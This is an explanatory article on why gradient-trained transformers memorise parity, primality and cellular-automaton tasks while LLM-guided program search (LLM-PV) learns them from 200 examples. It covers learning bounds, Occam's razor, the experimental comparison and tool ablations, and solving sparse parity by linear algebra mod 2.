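# Why gradient-trained language models memorise parity, primality and cellular-automaton tasks that program search learns from 200 examples

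## Two ways to learn a rule from labelled examples

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer gets inputs with their correct labels and must find a procedure for labelling new inputs. Most of its successes, such as recognising photographs and transcribing speech, come from neural networks, which are large formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. But neural networks trained in the usual way fail to learn some rules that a programmer can write in one line. The best known is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

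*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning such rules. The first trains transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on 200 labelled examples of each rule. The second, called LLM-PV, has an already trained language model write short programs from the examples and keeps the program that does best on examples the model has not seen. On most of the rules, the transformers did little better than chance on new inputs, while the best version of LLM-PV scored 100% on ten of the thirteen rules.

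### Fitting the examples and learning the rule

In a small version of the problem, the inputs are strings of four bits, each string has a label (1 for yes, 0 for no), and three examples are available: 0110 has label 0, 1000 has label 1 and 1011 has label 1. The rules "the number of ones is odd" and "the first bit is one" both fit all three. They disagree on 1100, which the parity rule labels 0 and the first-bit rule labels 1, and the examples don't determine which is right. Thirteen of the sixteen possible strings have no label yet, so 2^13 = 8,192 different ways of labelling all sixteen agree with the data. At 100 bits, the length that Singhal and colleagues used for their main comparison, there are about 10^30 strings, and 200 examples leave almost all of them unlabelled.

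Because many rules fit any given sample, experimenters hold some examples back. They give the learner a training set, use a validation set to choose between finished candidates, and use a test set only for the final score. Singhal and colleagues drew 200 examples per task, split them into 100 for training and 100 for validation, and tested on 10,000 new ones. The two labels are equally common in every task, so guessing scores 50% on average. Luck typically moves a guesser's score by about five percentage points on 100 validation examples, but by only about half a point on 10,000 test examples. A test score of 49.7% is therefore consistent with guessing, while 55% is not.

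A network can score 100% in training and 50% on the test set. One of the paper's smaller transformers, trained on 200 examples of a parity over ten fixed positions out of 100, got every training label right and 49.7% of the test labels. Random guessing would get all 200 training labels right about once in 10^60 tries, so the network did learn the labels, but it learned nothing that carries over to other strings. Such a network has memorised its examples, or overfitted. A lookup table that stores the 200 strings with their labels and guesses at random for any other string would score about the same.

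### Learning by gradients

A transformer classifier passes the string, as a sequence of symbols, through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a single number z. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability that the label is 1. The weights start out random, so p is initially unrelated to the label. Training compares p with the correct label using a loss called cross-entropy, which is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a p close to the correct label gives a loss near zero, and a p close to the wrong label gives a large loss. The gradient is the list of derivatives of this loss, averaged over a small batch of examples, with respect to every weight. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Singhal and colleagues used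 a common variant, AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step size to the recent history of its gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero. For the main comparison they used networks with between one and two billion weights, batches of 20 examples and 200 passes through the data.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit z is the predicted probability p minus the label, so an example that the network already labels correctly and confidently barely changes the weights. Once every training example is in that state, learning almost stops, whether the network counts the ones in each string or has memorised the strings with their labels. A network with a billion weights can easily memorise 200 labels.

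### Learning by listing programs

The other approach, which is older and cruder, tries programs in order of length. Given a programming language and an alphabet Σ of |Σ| symbols, such as the 128 ASCII characters, it goes through every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length. It discards strings that do not compile and runs the rest on the training examples, with a time limit because no general method can tell in advance whether a program will ever stop. It returns the first program that reproduces every label. Singhal and colleagues call this procedure "Length-First Program Search". It discards a program that gets 199 of 200 labels right like any other failure, and makes no use of how close the program came.

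On the toy problem, with x as a list of bits, the Python expression x[0] fits all three examples in four characters, and sum(x)%2 fits them in eight. The search reaches x[0] first, so it selects the first-bit rule over parity. If the true rule is parity, that selection is wrong, but one further example (1100, label 0) rules out x[0].

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a fixed set of candidate rules, the one with the fewest errors on the data. Listing programs does this literally. Gradient training tries to do it over a different set of candidates, all the functions that some setting of the weights can express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that ERM doesn't specify which candidates to consider or which one to choose when several fit equally well. Length-first search makes both choices explicit, since it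 considers all programs in the language and breaks ties by choosing the shortest. A network's tie-break is a by-product of the training procedure and is much harder to describe.

### How many examples a short program needs

Suppose that some program of L symbols computes the rule, and that the m training examples are independent draws from the same source as the inputs that come later. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program that length-first search returns has an error of at most

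[L ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)] / m.

Error here means the probability of mislabelling a new input, and δ is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. Singhal and colleagues prove the bound in an appendix, building on Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learnability.

The proof starts with a single rule that mislabels a fraction ε of all inputs. It labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − ε, and m independent ones with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A rule with a 10% error labels 200 examples correctly about once in 1.4 billion trials. This holds for one rule chosen beforehand, but the search tests many, and with enough candidates a bad one will fit by accident. With N candidates, the chance that any rule with an error of at least ε fits all m examples is at most N·e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m.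 There are at most |Σ|^L strings of L symbols, so ln N is at most L ln|Σ|, the first term of the bound. The other term contains the factor 2L² because L isn't known in advance, so the proof divides δ among all possible lengths, with shares that shrink as the square of the length.

For a program of 40 ASCII characters and δ = 0.01, the first term is 40 × 4.85, or about 194, and the second is ln 320,000, or about 12.7. The numerator is therefore about 207. At m = 200 the bound comes to an error of at most 103%, which is no information at all. At 1,000 examples it is about 21%, at 10,000 about 2%. The same calculation for other lengths:

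| Program length | m = 200 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters | 29% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 40 characters | empty | 21% | 2.1% |
| 100 characters | empty | 50% | 5.0% |

At 200 examples the ceiling falls below the coin's 50% only for programs of 18 characters or fewer.

Counting makes it plausible that the bound is empty there. There are 2^200 ways to label 200 examples and 128^40 = 2^280 strings of 40 characters. By count alone, there are enough strings to fit every labelling of the sample, including one produced by coin tosses, so finding a string that fits need not be evidence that it captures the rule. With 1,000 examples there are 2^1000 labellings but still only 2^280 strings, so an accidental fit is extremely unlikely.

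Singhal and colleagues print the bound beside some of their results as a floor on accuracy, using a much stricter δ of 10^(−10). At 200 examples, the floor is 0% for ten-position parity, for primality, and for parity after one step of a cellular automaton. The stricter δ adds only 18 to the numerator, so it does not explain the low floor. In the same table, LLM-PV scores 100% on all three tasks with 200 examples. This gap is no reason to doubt the result, because the bound is a worst-case ceiling on error that counts strings that do not compile and counts every respelling of a program separately. But the length bound alone cannot explain LLM-PV's success at this sample size, so something besides the shortness of the target must contribute.

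Growth rates alone can obscure this point. Galanti (2026), one of the paper's authors, writes in the blog post *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era* that learning a parity over k of n bits takes on the order of k log n examples. For 10 bits out of 100, k ln n is about 46, which looks well within 200 examples. But the reference program behind the paper's table gives the error bound a numerator of about 533, so a 10% ceiling on error takes more than 5,000 examples. The numerator also depends on how program length is measured. The figure of 533 counts characters, while counting Python tokens (whole names, numbers and operators) gives about 235 for the same program.

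Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, note that theorems of this family assume noiseless labels and independent examples from one distribution. A single wrong label makes length-first search reject the correct program. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the training distribution, so it does not explain why a program learned on 10-bit strings can also work on 100-bit strings.

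Exhaustive search becomes infeasible as programs get longer. There are 128^40, or about 2 × 10^84, strings of 40 characters. Singhal and colleagues calculate that even the 1.2 × 10^21 strings of ten characters would take some 37,000 years to check at a billion programs a second. Each further character adds only about five to the numerator of the bound but multiplies the number of strings by 128. Gradient training is much faster but can need far more examples. The researchers trained a network of 1.7 billion weights to a perfect training score in about two-thirds of a second per example. But theorems show that, for some rules, including parity, learners with access only to averages over the data need enormous numbers of examples.

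### Occam's razor and inductive bias

The preference for short descriptions is usually called Occam's razor. Its mathematical form dates from 1964, when Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting the next bit of a sequence by pooling all the programs that could have produced the sequence so far, with each program's weight halving for every extra bit of length. Leonid Levin made the construction rigorous around 1970 and in 1973 published a paper on universal search, the problem of finding such programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, retraces this history and proves that no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly.

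In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth brought the razor into the theory of learning from examples by showing that any fast procedure that always finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense. Two years later, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, they put the condition in terms of compression. The hypothesis must fit the sample and be sufficiently more compact than it. It need not be the shortest, which matters because finding the shortest is in general NP-hard (no fast method is known, and most computer scientists expect none).

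The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that these theorems are not evidence that simple rules are more likely to be true. The proof above uses only the number of candidates, not their simplicity, and short programs matter only because there are few of them. As a deliberately absurd example, Shalizi numbers all programs in order and admits only those whose number is p^(p^p), for a prime p no larger than the number of examples. Nearly all of these programs are gigantic. With 200 examples there are 46 such primes, and if one of the 46 programs fits the whole sample, its error is at most (ln 46 + ln 100)/200, about 4%, with the same δ of 0.01. This bound is lower than every entry for 200 examples in the table above, but none of the 46 programs will fit the examples of any rule one might care about. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same argument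 about classes in general, and add that whether a single rule counts as simple depends on the language one writes it in.

So a small set of candidates makes a fit trustworthy, but the learner can find a fit only if the set contains a rule that matches the data. The choice of set is part of the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Every learner needs such a bias because the data don't determine the labels of unseen cases. The bias can be a restriction on the candidates, as with Shalizi's 46 programs, or a preference among them, as with the order in which length-first search tries programs. Restriction explains little about large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones, and standard networks still fitted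 them almost perfectly. A network that can fit random labels can fit nearly anything, so its inductive bias lies mainly in which of the many fitting functions training reaches.

Several parts of the system influence which function the network learns. The architecture makes some functions easy to express and others hard. The initial weights also matter. Sterkenburg describes work by Chris Mingard and co-authors (2025), who drew the weights of a simple network at random and found that the probability of getting a particular function falls exponentially with the length of its compressed description. This is a bias towards simplicity as measured by one compression algorithm, and a rule that is short in Python need not be short by that measure. The optimiser adds another bias. In linear regression with more features than examples, Zhang and co-workers proved that SGD always converges to the solution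 with the smallest weights, even though the loss does not reward small weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the learned function as the product of interactions between architecture, initialisation, optimisation, data and scale.

The output format is a further source of bias. Python has a sum function and a remainder operator, so a few characters of code can compute parity for strings of any length, whereas a network has to build the function out of weighted sums. Earlier training may be the strongest source. A language model trained on a lot of human code is far more likely to write a standard primality test than a random string of the same length. Singhal and colleagues compared LLM-PV with a transformer that started from random weights. The two differed in output format, earlier training and search procedure, so we cannot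 yet tell from the size of the gap which difference produced it.

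## The comparison experiment and its program-search method

Singhal and colleagues compared LLM-PV with more than a dozen other learners on thirteen tasks. In four tasks the label is the parity of all 100 bits, of the first 50, or of three or ten positions that the researchers picked at random. In two others the label is 1 if a fixed pattern, 10101010 or 00111111, occurs anywhere in the string. The remaining seven cover palindromes; correctly nested brackets of two kinds (Dyck-2); whether a 100-digit number is prime; whether that number plus 47 is prime; parity after one step of a cellular automaton, a rule that rewrites each bit according to its neighbours; the parity of a SHA-256 hash, a scrambling function from cryptography; and CycleCount, a task on graphs. Some runs change mainly the proposer, its tools or the required output, and these are better evidence about the cause of the gap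 than the headline scores.

### From 200 examples to one program

LLM-PV first prompts GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model run at its highest reasoning setting, to write a short Python function f(x) that computes the label. The prompt contains 100 of the 200 labelled examples, the type of symbol (bits or digits) and the length of the strings. The model receives the same prompt up to five times and returns one candidate function each time, so the candidates differ only because its output is partly random.

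Ordinary code does the rest. It discards any candidate whose text repeats an earlier one, then compiles the others and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty programs can do no damage. It rejects any candidate that crashes, or returns no answer on any of the 200 examples. It then counts each remaining candidate's errors on the 100 validation examples, which the proposer has never seen, and keeps the one with the fewest, choosing the earlier candidate in a tie. Only this program runs on the 10,000 test inputs.

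Errors on the examples in the prompt don't affect selection, so a function that mislabels ten of them would still be chosen if it scored highest on the validation set. The validation score also shows, before the test, whether the search has failed. If all five candidates are no better than coin tosses, the best will typically score about 56% on 100 validation examples, and the chance that any of them scores 100% is 5 in 2^100.

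Program search can also overfit. Singhal and colleagues gave LLM-PV ten examples in total, five for the prompt and five for validation. On all three tasks they tried, it returned programs that fitted the training examples perfectly but scored between 49% and 51% on the test. Too many short programs fit a handful of examples, and five validation examples are too few to choose between them.

The prompt also gives the proposer information that is not in the data. One version requires the answer to be "a direct logical or mathematical expression, not a machine learning model", which indicates that a compact exact rule is expected. The networks trained by gradient descent get no such hint. The researchers compared five wordings and got matching results, but all five request a concise or compact function built from explicit operations. The matching results show that phrasing matters little, but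 they don't show how well the proposer would do if the prompt asked only for accurate predictions.

### What the guarantee requires of the proposer

Proposition 4.1 in the paper states when this procedure works. Let p be the probability that a single usable candidate has a true error of at most ε, given the examples in the prompt. Let k be the number of candidates, m the number of validation examples and δ the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. If

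k ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the selected program has an error of at most

ε + 2·√( ln(4k/δ) / (2m) ).

The proof bounds two ways the search can fail, each with probability at most δ/2. The first is that none of the k independent candidates is good. This has probability (1 − p)^k, which the condition on k keeps below δ/2. The second is that the validation scores are far from the true errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the deviation for each of the k candidates. The deviation enters the bound twice because the selected program may look better than it is and the good candidate may look worse.

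With the experiment's k = 5 and a δ of 0.05, the first condition is (1 − p)^5 ≤ 0.025, which requires p to be at least 0.52. The proposer has to produce a good program about half the time. If it does so less often, more candidates can make up for it:

| Chance that one candidate is good | Chance of at least one good candidate in five | Candidates needed for the guarantee at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
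| 50% | 97% | 6 |
| 20% | 67% | 17 |
| 10% | 41% | 36 |
| 1% | 5% | 368 |

Even 368 attempts is far fewer than the 10^84 strings of 40 characters. Singhal and colleagues call 1/p the effective size of the search and compare it with the |Σ|^L strings that exhaustive search has to go through. But they did not measure p, and they leave to future work when a language model puts enough probability on correct programs. The results allow only a rough estimate of p. If each of the ten perfect scores came from a single run of five candidates, and p were the same for all ten tasks, p would have to be about 0.42 for an even chance of succeeding on all ten.

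With m = 100, the validation term equals 2 × √(5.99/200), or about 0.35. The proposition therefore guarantees only 65% accuracy, even if the proposer returns an exactly correct program (ε = 0). Reducing the term to 0.05 would take nearly 4,800 validation examples.

The error bound is much tighter when the selected program makes no validation errors, as an exactly correct program must. The counting argument behind the length bound then applies, with five candidates in place of all the strings of a given length. With δ again at 0.05, the error is at most (ln 5 + ln 20)/100, or 4.6%. The 10,000 test inputs tighten the bound further, since a single program that gets them all right has an error below 0.03% at the same confidence.

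This explains part of the puzzle that the length bound left open at 200 examples. That bound covers every program of 40 characters, which adds about 194 to the numerator. The validation step compares only five programs, which adds ln 5, or about 1.6. A perfect fit on the validation set is therefore strong evidence, even though a perfect fit on the training set, found by searching all short programs, might be an accident. The proposer must still include the right program among the five, and the proposition does not explain how it does so.

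### The other learners

The main gradient-trained baselines are transformers that use the architectures of three published language models, Qwen3-1.7B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, but start from random weights. Each trained for 200 passes over all 200 examples in batches of 20, for a total of 2,000 updates, with a learning rate of 10^(−5).

For the fine-tuning baselines, the researchers started from the published weights of the same three models, which had already been trained on text and code. They adjusted the last two, four or eight layers, or the whole network, and searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. The models fitted all the training labels when the whole network was adjusted, but sometimes fitted only part of them when just a few layers were.

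For each task and input length, Singhal and colleagues report the fine-tuned model with the best test accuracy. Selecting on the test set inflates the score, which favours the baseline and explains some of the small departures from 50%. The best of a dozen random guessers on 10,000 test inputs would score about 50.8%, and the best fine-tuned models scored between 50.7% and 51.3% on the four parities at length 100.

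In in-context learning, a language model gets all 200 labelled examples in its prompt, followed by a new input, and outputs a label directly, without any change to its weights. Singhal and colleagues used three instruction-tuned models with 30 billion weights or more (Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-Coder-30B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B). They tested each on 100 inputs instead of 10,000, so chance alone shifts scores by about five points. One model's 54% on the hash task is therefore not evidence of learning, though they call in-context learning the strongest baseline on that task because of it. If three models guess on 100 inputs each, at least one will reach 54% more than half the time.

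The comparison also includes older methods, which treat each position in the string as a column in a table. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees. Support vector machines, a kernel method, classify an input by its similarity to labelled ones. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines candidate solutions. The researchers used validation data to choose the settings for all four. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained for small tables, and it predicts labels for a new table without further training.

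Finally, the comparison includes two agent systems, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, which automate the work of a machine-learning engineer by repeatedly writing code that trains models, running it and checking the results. Both used GPT-5-Thinking with tools. LLM-PV uses the same model to propose programs.

The scores at length 100 look like this when grouped by kind of learner, taking the best result in each group:

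| Learner | Highest score on any of the 13 tasks | Tasks above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers from scratch | 58.8% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 65.7% | 3 |
| In-context learning | 61% | 1 |
| Trees, kernel method, genetic algorithm | 87.1% | 2 |
| TabPFN | 65.4% | 1 |
| AIDE-ML | 55.5% | 0 |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools | 100% | 12 |

The 87.1% is the genetic algorithm's score on palindromes, a task on which all four of the older methods did far better than any transformer. Failure on these tasks is therefore not peculiar to gradient training, and neither is partial success. On the parities, support vector machines and forests that use no gradient training of a network did as badly as the transformers. (LLM-PV also did about as well as the older methods on ordinary tables of data, where a short exact rule may not exist.)

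### Learning rates, batch sizes and more data

A single learning rate is a thin basis for saying that a method fails, since a rate that is too low can prevent learning and one that is too high can destroy it. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B from scratch at eight learning rates, from 8 down to 8 × 10^(−7), each a tenth of the one before. In a second sweep they tried batches of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 examples. Both sweeps covered three tasks (ten-position parity, the pattern 00111111 and palindromes) at five lengths, with 200 examples and 200 passes throughout. The best scores over each sweep were:

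| Task | Varied setting | Length 20 | Length 30 | Length 50 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-position parity | learning rate | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Ten-position parity | batch size | 50.8% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Pattern 00111111 | learning rate | 100% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 56.9% |
| Pattern 00111111 | batch size | 97.7% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 65.5% |
| Palindromes | learning rate | 72.4% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
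| Palindromes | batch size | 68.6% | 53.9% | 50.8% | 49.6% |

For parity, the four highest learning rates gave exactly 50.0% at every length. A network that gives every input the same label would get that score on a balanced test set, so these runs had probably broken down. That leaves four usable rates and twenty scores. The best of twenty random guessers should score about 50.9%, so the 51.1% in the table is unremarkable.

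Given the sweeps, a badly chosen learning rate or batch size is unlikely to explain the parity result at this sample size. The sweeps also show that the same network, with the same 200 examples, can learn a pattern task well when the strings are short. Tuning clearly matters on that task, since the score at length 50 ranged from 50% to 87.9% depending on the learning rate. The sweeps do not vary the number of examples or passes, the size of the network, or the order of the examples, and any of these could matter more.

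In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied the number of training examples. They trained BLOOM-75M, a network with 75 million weights, on 10, 100, 200, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples of ten-position parity, cellular-automaton parity and primality. Each run made 1,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate of 10^(−5), with batches of 10 for sets of fewer than 1,000 examples and 256 for larger sets. With 100,000 examples, this took about 391,000 updates. At length 100, the network fitted at least 99.6% of its training labels at every sample size. Its test accuracy stayed at chance on the two parity tasks and rose to about 60% on primality.

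This network is less than a tenth of the size of those in the main comparison and was trained with only one learning rate, so the evidence that larger samples don't help is less thorough than the evidence that other learning rates don't. There is also an exception on cellular-automaton parity, where 100,000 examples brought the same network to 99.9% on 20-bit strings, though it remained at chance on 25-bit strings.

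### The role of tools

In the main runs, GPT-5-Thinking could execute code while working on a proposal. LLM-PV scored 100% on ten of the thirteen tasks, 96.9% on CycleCount and 80.6% on the shifted primality task, and performed at chance on the hash. Without tools, the same model and method solved only full parity.

This ablation, the most important in the paper, shows that most of these tasks require the model to compute while it proposes programs. A strong language model, programs as output, and selection on held-out data are not enough without that computation.

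The reasoning traces that Singhal and colleagues published suggest why full parity is the exception. The model quickly checked the data, guessed that the label was the parity of the whole string, and confirmed the guess on every example. Full parity is a single familiar rule, so the model had nothing to search for. Ten-position parity has 17 trillion possible sets of positions, and in the trace, the model solves a system of linear equations in arithmetic mod 2. For 100 equations in 100 unknowns, that takes well over 100,000 operations on single bits. A script can do this in a moment, but a model that has to write out each step cannot do it within the 20,000 tokens (word fragments) that the researchers allowed per call.

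The primality result is harder to explain this way. GPT-5-Thinking can surely write a primality test without tools, and because the validation step checks every candidate, a correct test would have won even if the model had only guessed that the rule was primality. Without tools, the model evidently did not produce a working one. In the published trace with code execution, it first tried the last digit and the sum of the digits, then found that remainders after division by small numbers predicted most labels, and only then tried a full primality test. The final program drew on the model's knowledge of number theory, but the model reached it through failed experiments on the data.

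In-context learning was also unreliable when the models could execute code but were still asked for labels rather than a program. This shows that the models often did not look for a rule unless the task required one, even though a model with tools could in principle find the rule, run it on the test input and report only the label.

MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML provide a closer control. They had GPT-5-Thinking, code execution and repeated attempts, yet AIDE-ML stayed between about 49% and 55.5% on every task. Both systems search for a good way to train a predictor, and such a search will rarely find the correct rule, even though LLM-PV's scores show that the underlying model can. This comparison supports Singhal and colleagues' conclusion that the output space matters, but it does not isolate the output completely, because the agents' instructions and working procedures also differ from LLM-PV's.

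Open-weight proposers, whose weights anyone can download, mostly failed. OLMo-3-32B reached 83.5% on the pattern 00111111 and Qwen3-30B reached 80.4% on nested brackets, but most of the other scores were near chance. The lack of tools may also explain these failures, as well as weaker models, since GPT-5-Thinking without tools failed on twelve tasks too. DeepSeek-Coder dates from 2023, Llama 3.2 from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so the ablation is poor evidence about what open-weight proposers could do at the end of 2026.

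Singhal and colleagues added the tool ablation late in the paper's history, and it changed their explanation of the results. In the October 2025 version, they called the method LLM-ERM and compared it with transformers, fine-tuning and in-context learning. They concluded from the sweeps that the networks' failure was "a limitation of SGD on these tasks". In later versions they renamed the method and added the shifted primality task, CycleCount and the older learning methods. They added the agents and the runs without tools in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In that version's discussion, they attribute much of the gain to "programmatic search", in which the model writes code, inspects failures and refines its hypotheses, and they list dependence on a capable agent as a limitation. In the abstract, however, they still credit the language model's prior, its built-in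 preference for plausible programs, and do not mention tools.

GPT-5-Thinking was itself trained with gradients, on far more data than 200 examples, which complicates describing this as a contest between gradients and program search. LLM-PV makes no gradient updates on the new task, as the paper claims, but the knowledge that makes its proposals useful came from that earlier training. The fine-tuned models had earlier training as well, but they were much smaller than the 30-billion-weight models in the in-context runs, and they had to express what they learned as a change in weights.

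### How much searching five candidates conceal

LLM-PV does not use validation results to adapt its proposals, as Singhal and colleagues emphasise, and its guarantee depends on this. If the proposer revised its first program in response to its validation score, the second program would depend on the validation examples, and a good score on them would be weaker evidence that the program generalises. After enough rounds, the proposer could fit the validation set as thoroughly as a network fits its training set.

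The "no feedback" condition applies only to the validation set. Within each proposal, which counts as a single candidate, a model with tools writes a program, runs it on the 100 training examples and revises it based on the errors. In the published trace for the cellular-automaton task, the model first tries simple parity checks and a linear rule, both of which fail. It then searches through combinations of features it has devised, such as the bits at the ends of the string and the number of changes between neighbouring bits, until one combination fits every label.

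A proposed program can run a very large search. For example, a short script can test all 161,700 ways of choosing three positions out of 100 and return the one whose parity matches the labels. This is empirical risk minimisation by enumeration. The language model contributes by choosing a family of rules that is small enough to search or has a fast algorithm.

The hidden search does not weaken the statistical guarantee. The model may try many programs on the training examples, but the search does not use the validation set, and only five programs are tested on it. The hidden search does affect the comparison with exhaustive search. In the tool-using runs, p is the probability that an entire working session ends in a good program, so 1/p counts sessions rather than programs. Comparing 1/p with the number of possible strings therefore understates the size of the search.

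A related system provides evidence that feedback improves program search. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes a method from the company CoreThink AI that also learns programs from about 100 examples without changing the main language model's weights. Its programs are arrangements of ten building blocks, some ordinary code and some small neural networks, each with declared input and output types. The method compares a program's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through these types to determine what each earlier step should have produced. When Bhat replaced this guided search with random sampling from the same set of well-typed programs, at the same budget, the median program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%.

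The setting is different because Bhat's benchmarks test coding and software tool use, and random sampling is much weaker than proposals from GPT-5-Thinking. Still, the drop is consistent with the tool ablation. In both cases, the set of possible programs stayed the same, and performance collapsed when the search could no longer learn from its errors on the examples.

Each GPT-5-Thinking call had a time limit of 20 minutes. The five calls for a task are independent, so they could take up to 100 minutes if run one after another, or 20 minutes if run at the same time. Training the network of 1.7 billion weights on 200 examples took a little over two minutes. LLM-PV can therefore be much slower on a given task, even without counting the time spent training GPT-5-Thinking.

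## Random sparse parity: why gradient training memorises

In the sparse parity task, the label is the parity of ten positions that Singhal and colleagues picked at random from 100. The learner only has to find those positions. An easier version uses three positions instead of ten.

| Learner, on strings of 100 bits | Ten hidden positions | Three hidden positions |
|---|---|---|
| Three transformers from scratch, 200 examples | 50.3% to 51.3% | 49.7% to 54.3% |
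| Three fine-tuned language models, 200 examples | 50.4% to 50.7% | 50.7% to 51.0% |
| BLOOM-75M from scratch, 100,000 examples | 50.7% | not run |
| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, predicting labels directly | 79% | 75% |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools | 100% | 100% |

BLOOM-75M scored 99.8% on its 100,000 training examples, while LLM-PV also solved the ten-position task in a run with only 100.

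Memorisation alone can explain BLOOM-75M's above-chance score of 53.9% on 20-bit strings after 100,000 examples, provided that test strings could repeat training strings. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and 100,000 random draws cover about 9% of them. A lookup table that stored the right labels for those 9% and guessed the rest would score 54.5%. At 25 bits, where the training set covers only 0.3% of the strings, the model scored 49.8%.

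The DeepSeek-Coder architecture scored 54.3% on three-position parity, which is too high to be luck on 10,000 test inputs but probably doesn't reflect learning. A network that was starting to learn the positions should do better on short strings, with 1,140 possible triples, than on long ones, with 161,700. But the best from-scratch score on the same task was lower on shorter strings, at 50.6% for 20 bits and 51.4% for 50 bits.

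When GPT-5-Thinking predicted labels directly, each test input was a separate attempt. It would score 79% if it found the ten positions in 58% of its attempts and guessed in the rest. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model that also had tools, scored 45% when predicting labels directly and 100% as the proposer in LLM-PV.

### Why 100 examples are enough

There are C(100, 10) = 17,310,309,456,440 ways to choose ten positions out of 100. This is about 2^44, so it takes 44 bits to specify one of them. Each label supplies at most one bit, so no method can reliably find the positions from fewer than about 44 examples.

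Few more examples are needed. A wrong set of ten positions gives the right label for a random string with probability 1/2, so it fits 100 random examples with probability 2^(−100). There are about 1.7 × 10^13 wrong sets, so the expected number that fit all 100 examples is about 10^(−17). With 50 examples, the expected number is about 0.015.

The bound based on program length, which gave no guarantee for this task at 200 examples, also has to allow for programs that are wrong on only a few inputs. But a parity over the wrong set of bits mislabels half of all inputs, and there are only 2^44 possible parities.

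The prompt did not tell GPT-5-Thinking that the rule was a parity, or how many positions it used. If the model considers parities over any number of positions, there are 2^100 candidates, and 100 examples leave one wrong candidate on average. A preference for short rules then has to separate the true parity from any wrong ones that remain, which it does easily here.

### Solving for the hidden positions

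Checking 17 trillion sets one by one would take a long time, but linear algebra avoids the search. Let c₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other positions. Each labelled string is then a linear equation in arithmetic mod 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Here is a small case with four positions:

| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
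| 0110 | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
| 1011 | 1 | c₁ + c₃ + c₄ = 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0 |

Adding two equations cancels every unknown that occurs in both. Adding the equations for 0110 and 0111 gives c₄ = 1. Adding those for 1100 and 0110 gives c₁ + c₃ = 0, so c₁ and c₃ are equal. The equation for 1011, c₁ + c₃ + c₄ = 1, follows from these two results and adds no information. Two solutions remain. If c₁ and c₃ are 0, c₂ is 1 and the hidden positions are 2 and 4. If c₁ and c₃ are 1, c₂ is 0 and the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4. A fifth example, 1000 with label 0, gives c₁ = 0, so the hidden positions are 2 and 4.

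The string 1011 was useless because it is the sum, bit by bit, of 1100 and 0111. This can also happen with 100 random strings of 100 bits. If the first i strings are independent, their sums make up 2^i of the 2^100 possible strings, so the next string is independent of them with probability 1 − 2^(i−100). This probability is 1/2 for the last string, 3/4 for the one before it, 7/8 for the one before that, and so on. The product of all 100 probabilities is 0.289, so 100 equations in 100 unknowns have a single solution 29% of the time. They have two solutions 58% of the time and four solutions 13% of the time.

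The extra solutions are easy to recognise because they behave like random sets, which contain about 50 of the 100 positions. A random set has about a 10^(−17) chance of containing ten or fewer, so the sparse solution is the right one. If the proposer returned a wrong solution, that solution would mislabel about half of the validation examples. A few extra examples also remove the ambiguity. Abbe and Sandon (2018) point out in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that n plus a multiple of log n examples are enough to reconstruct the set.

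Solving such a system is how GPT-5-Thinking found the ten positions in its published trace. The method depends on correct labels.

The run with 100 examples was harder if Singhal and colleagues split them evenly between prompt and validation, as they did in the main runs. The model would then have had 50 equations in 100 unknowns, with at least 2^50 solutions. A script can still find the sparse one in seconds. It repeatedly picks 50 positions at random, assumes the other 50 are irrelevant, and solves for the ones it picked. All ten hidden positions fall within the chosen half about once in 1,700 tries, and the script can recognise the solution because it has only ten ones, whereas a wrong one typically has about 25.

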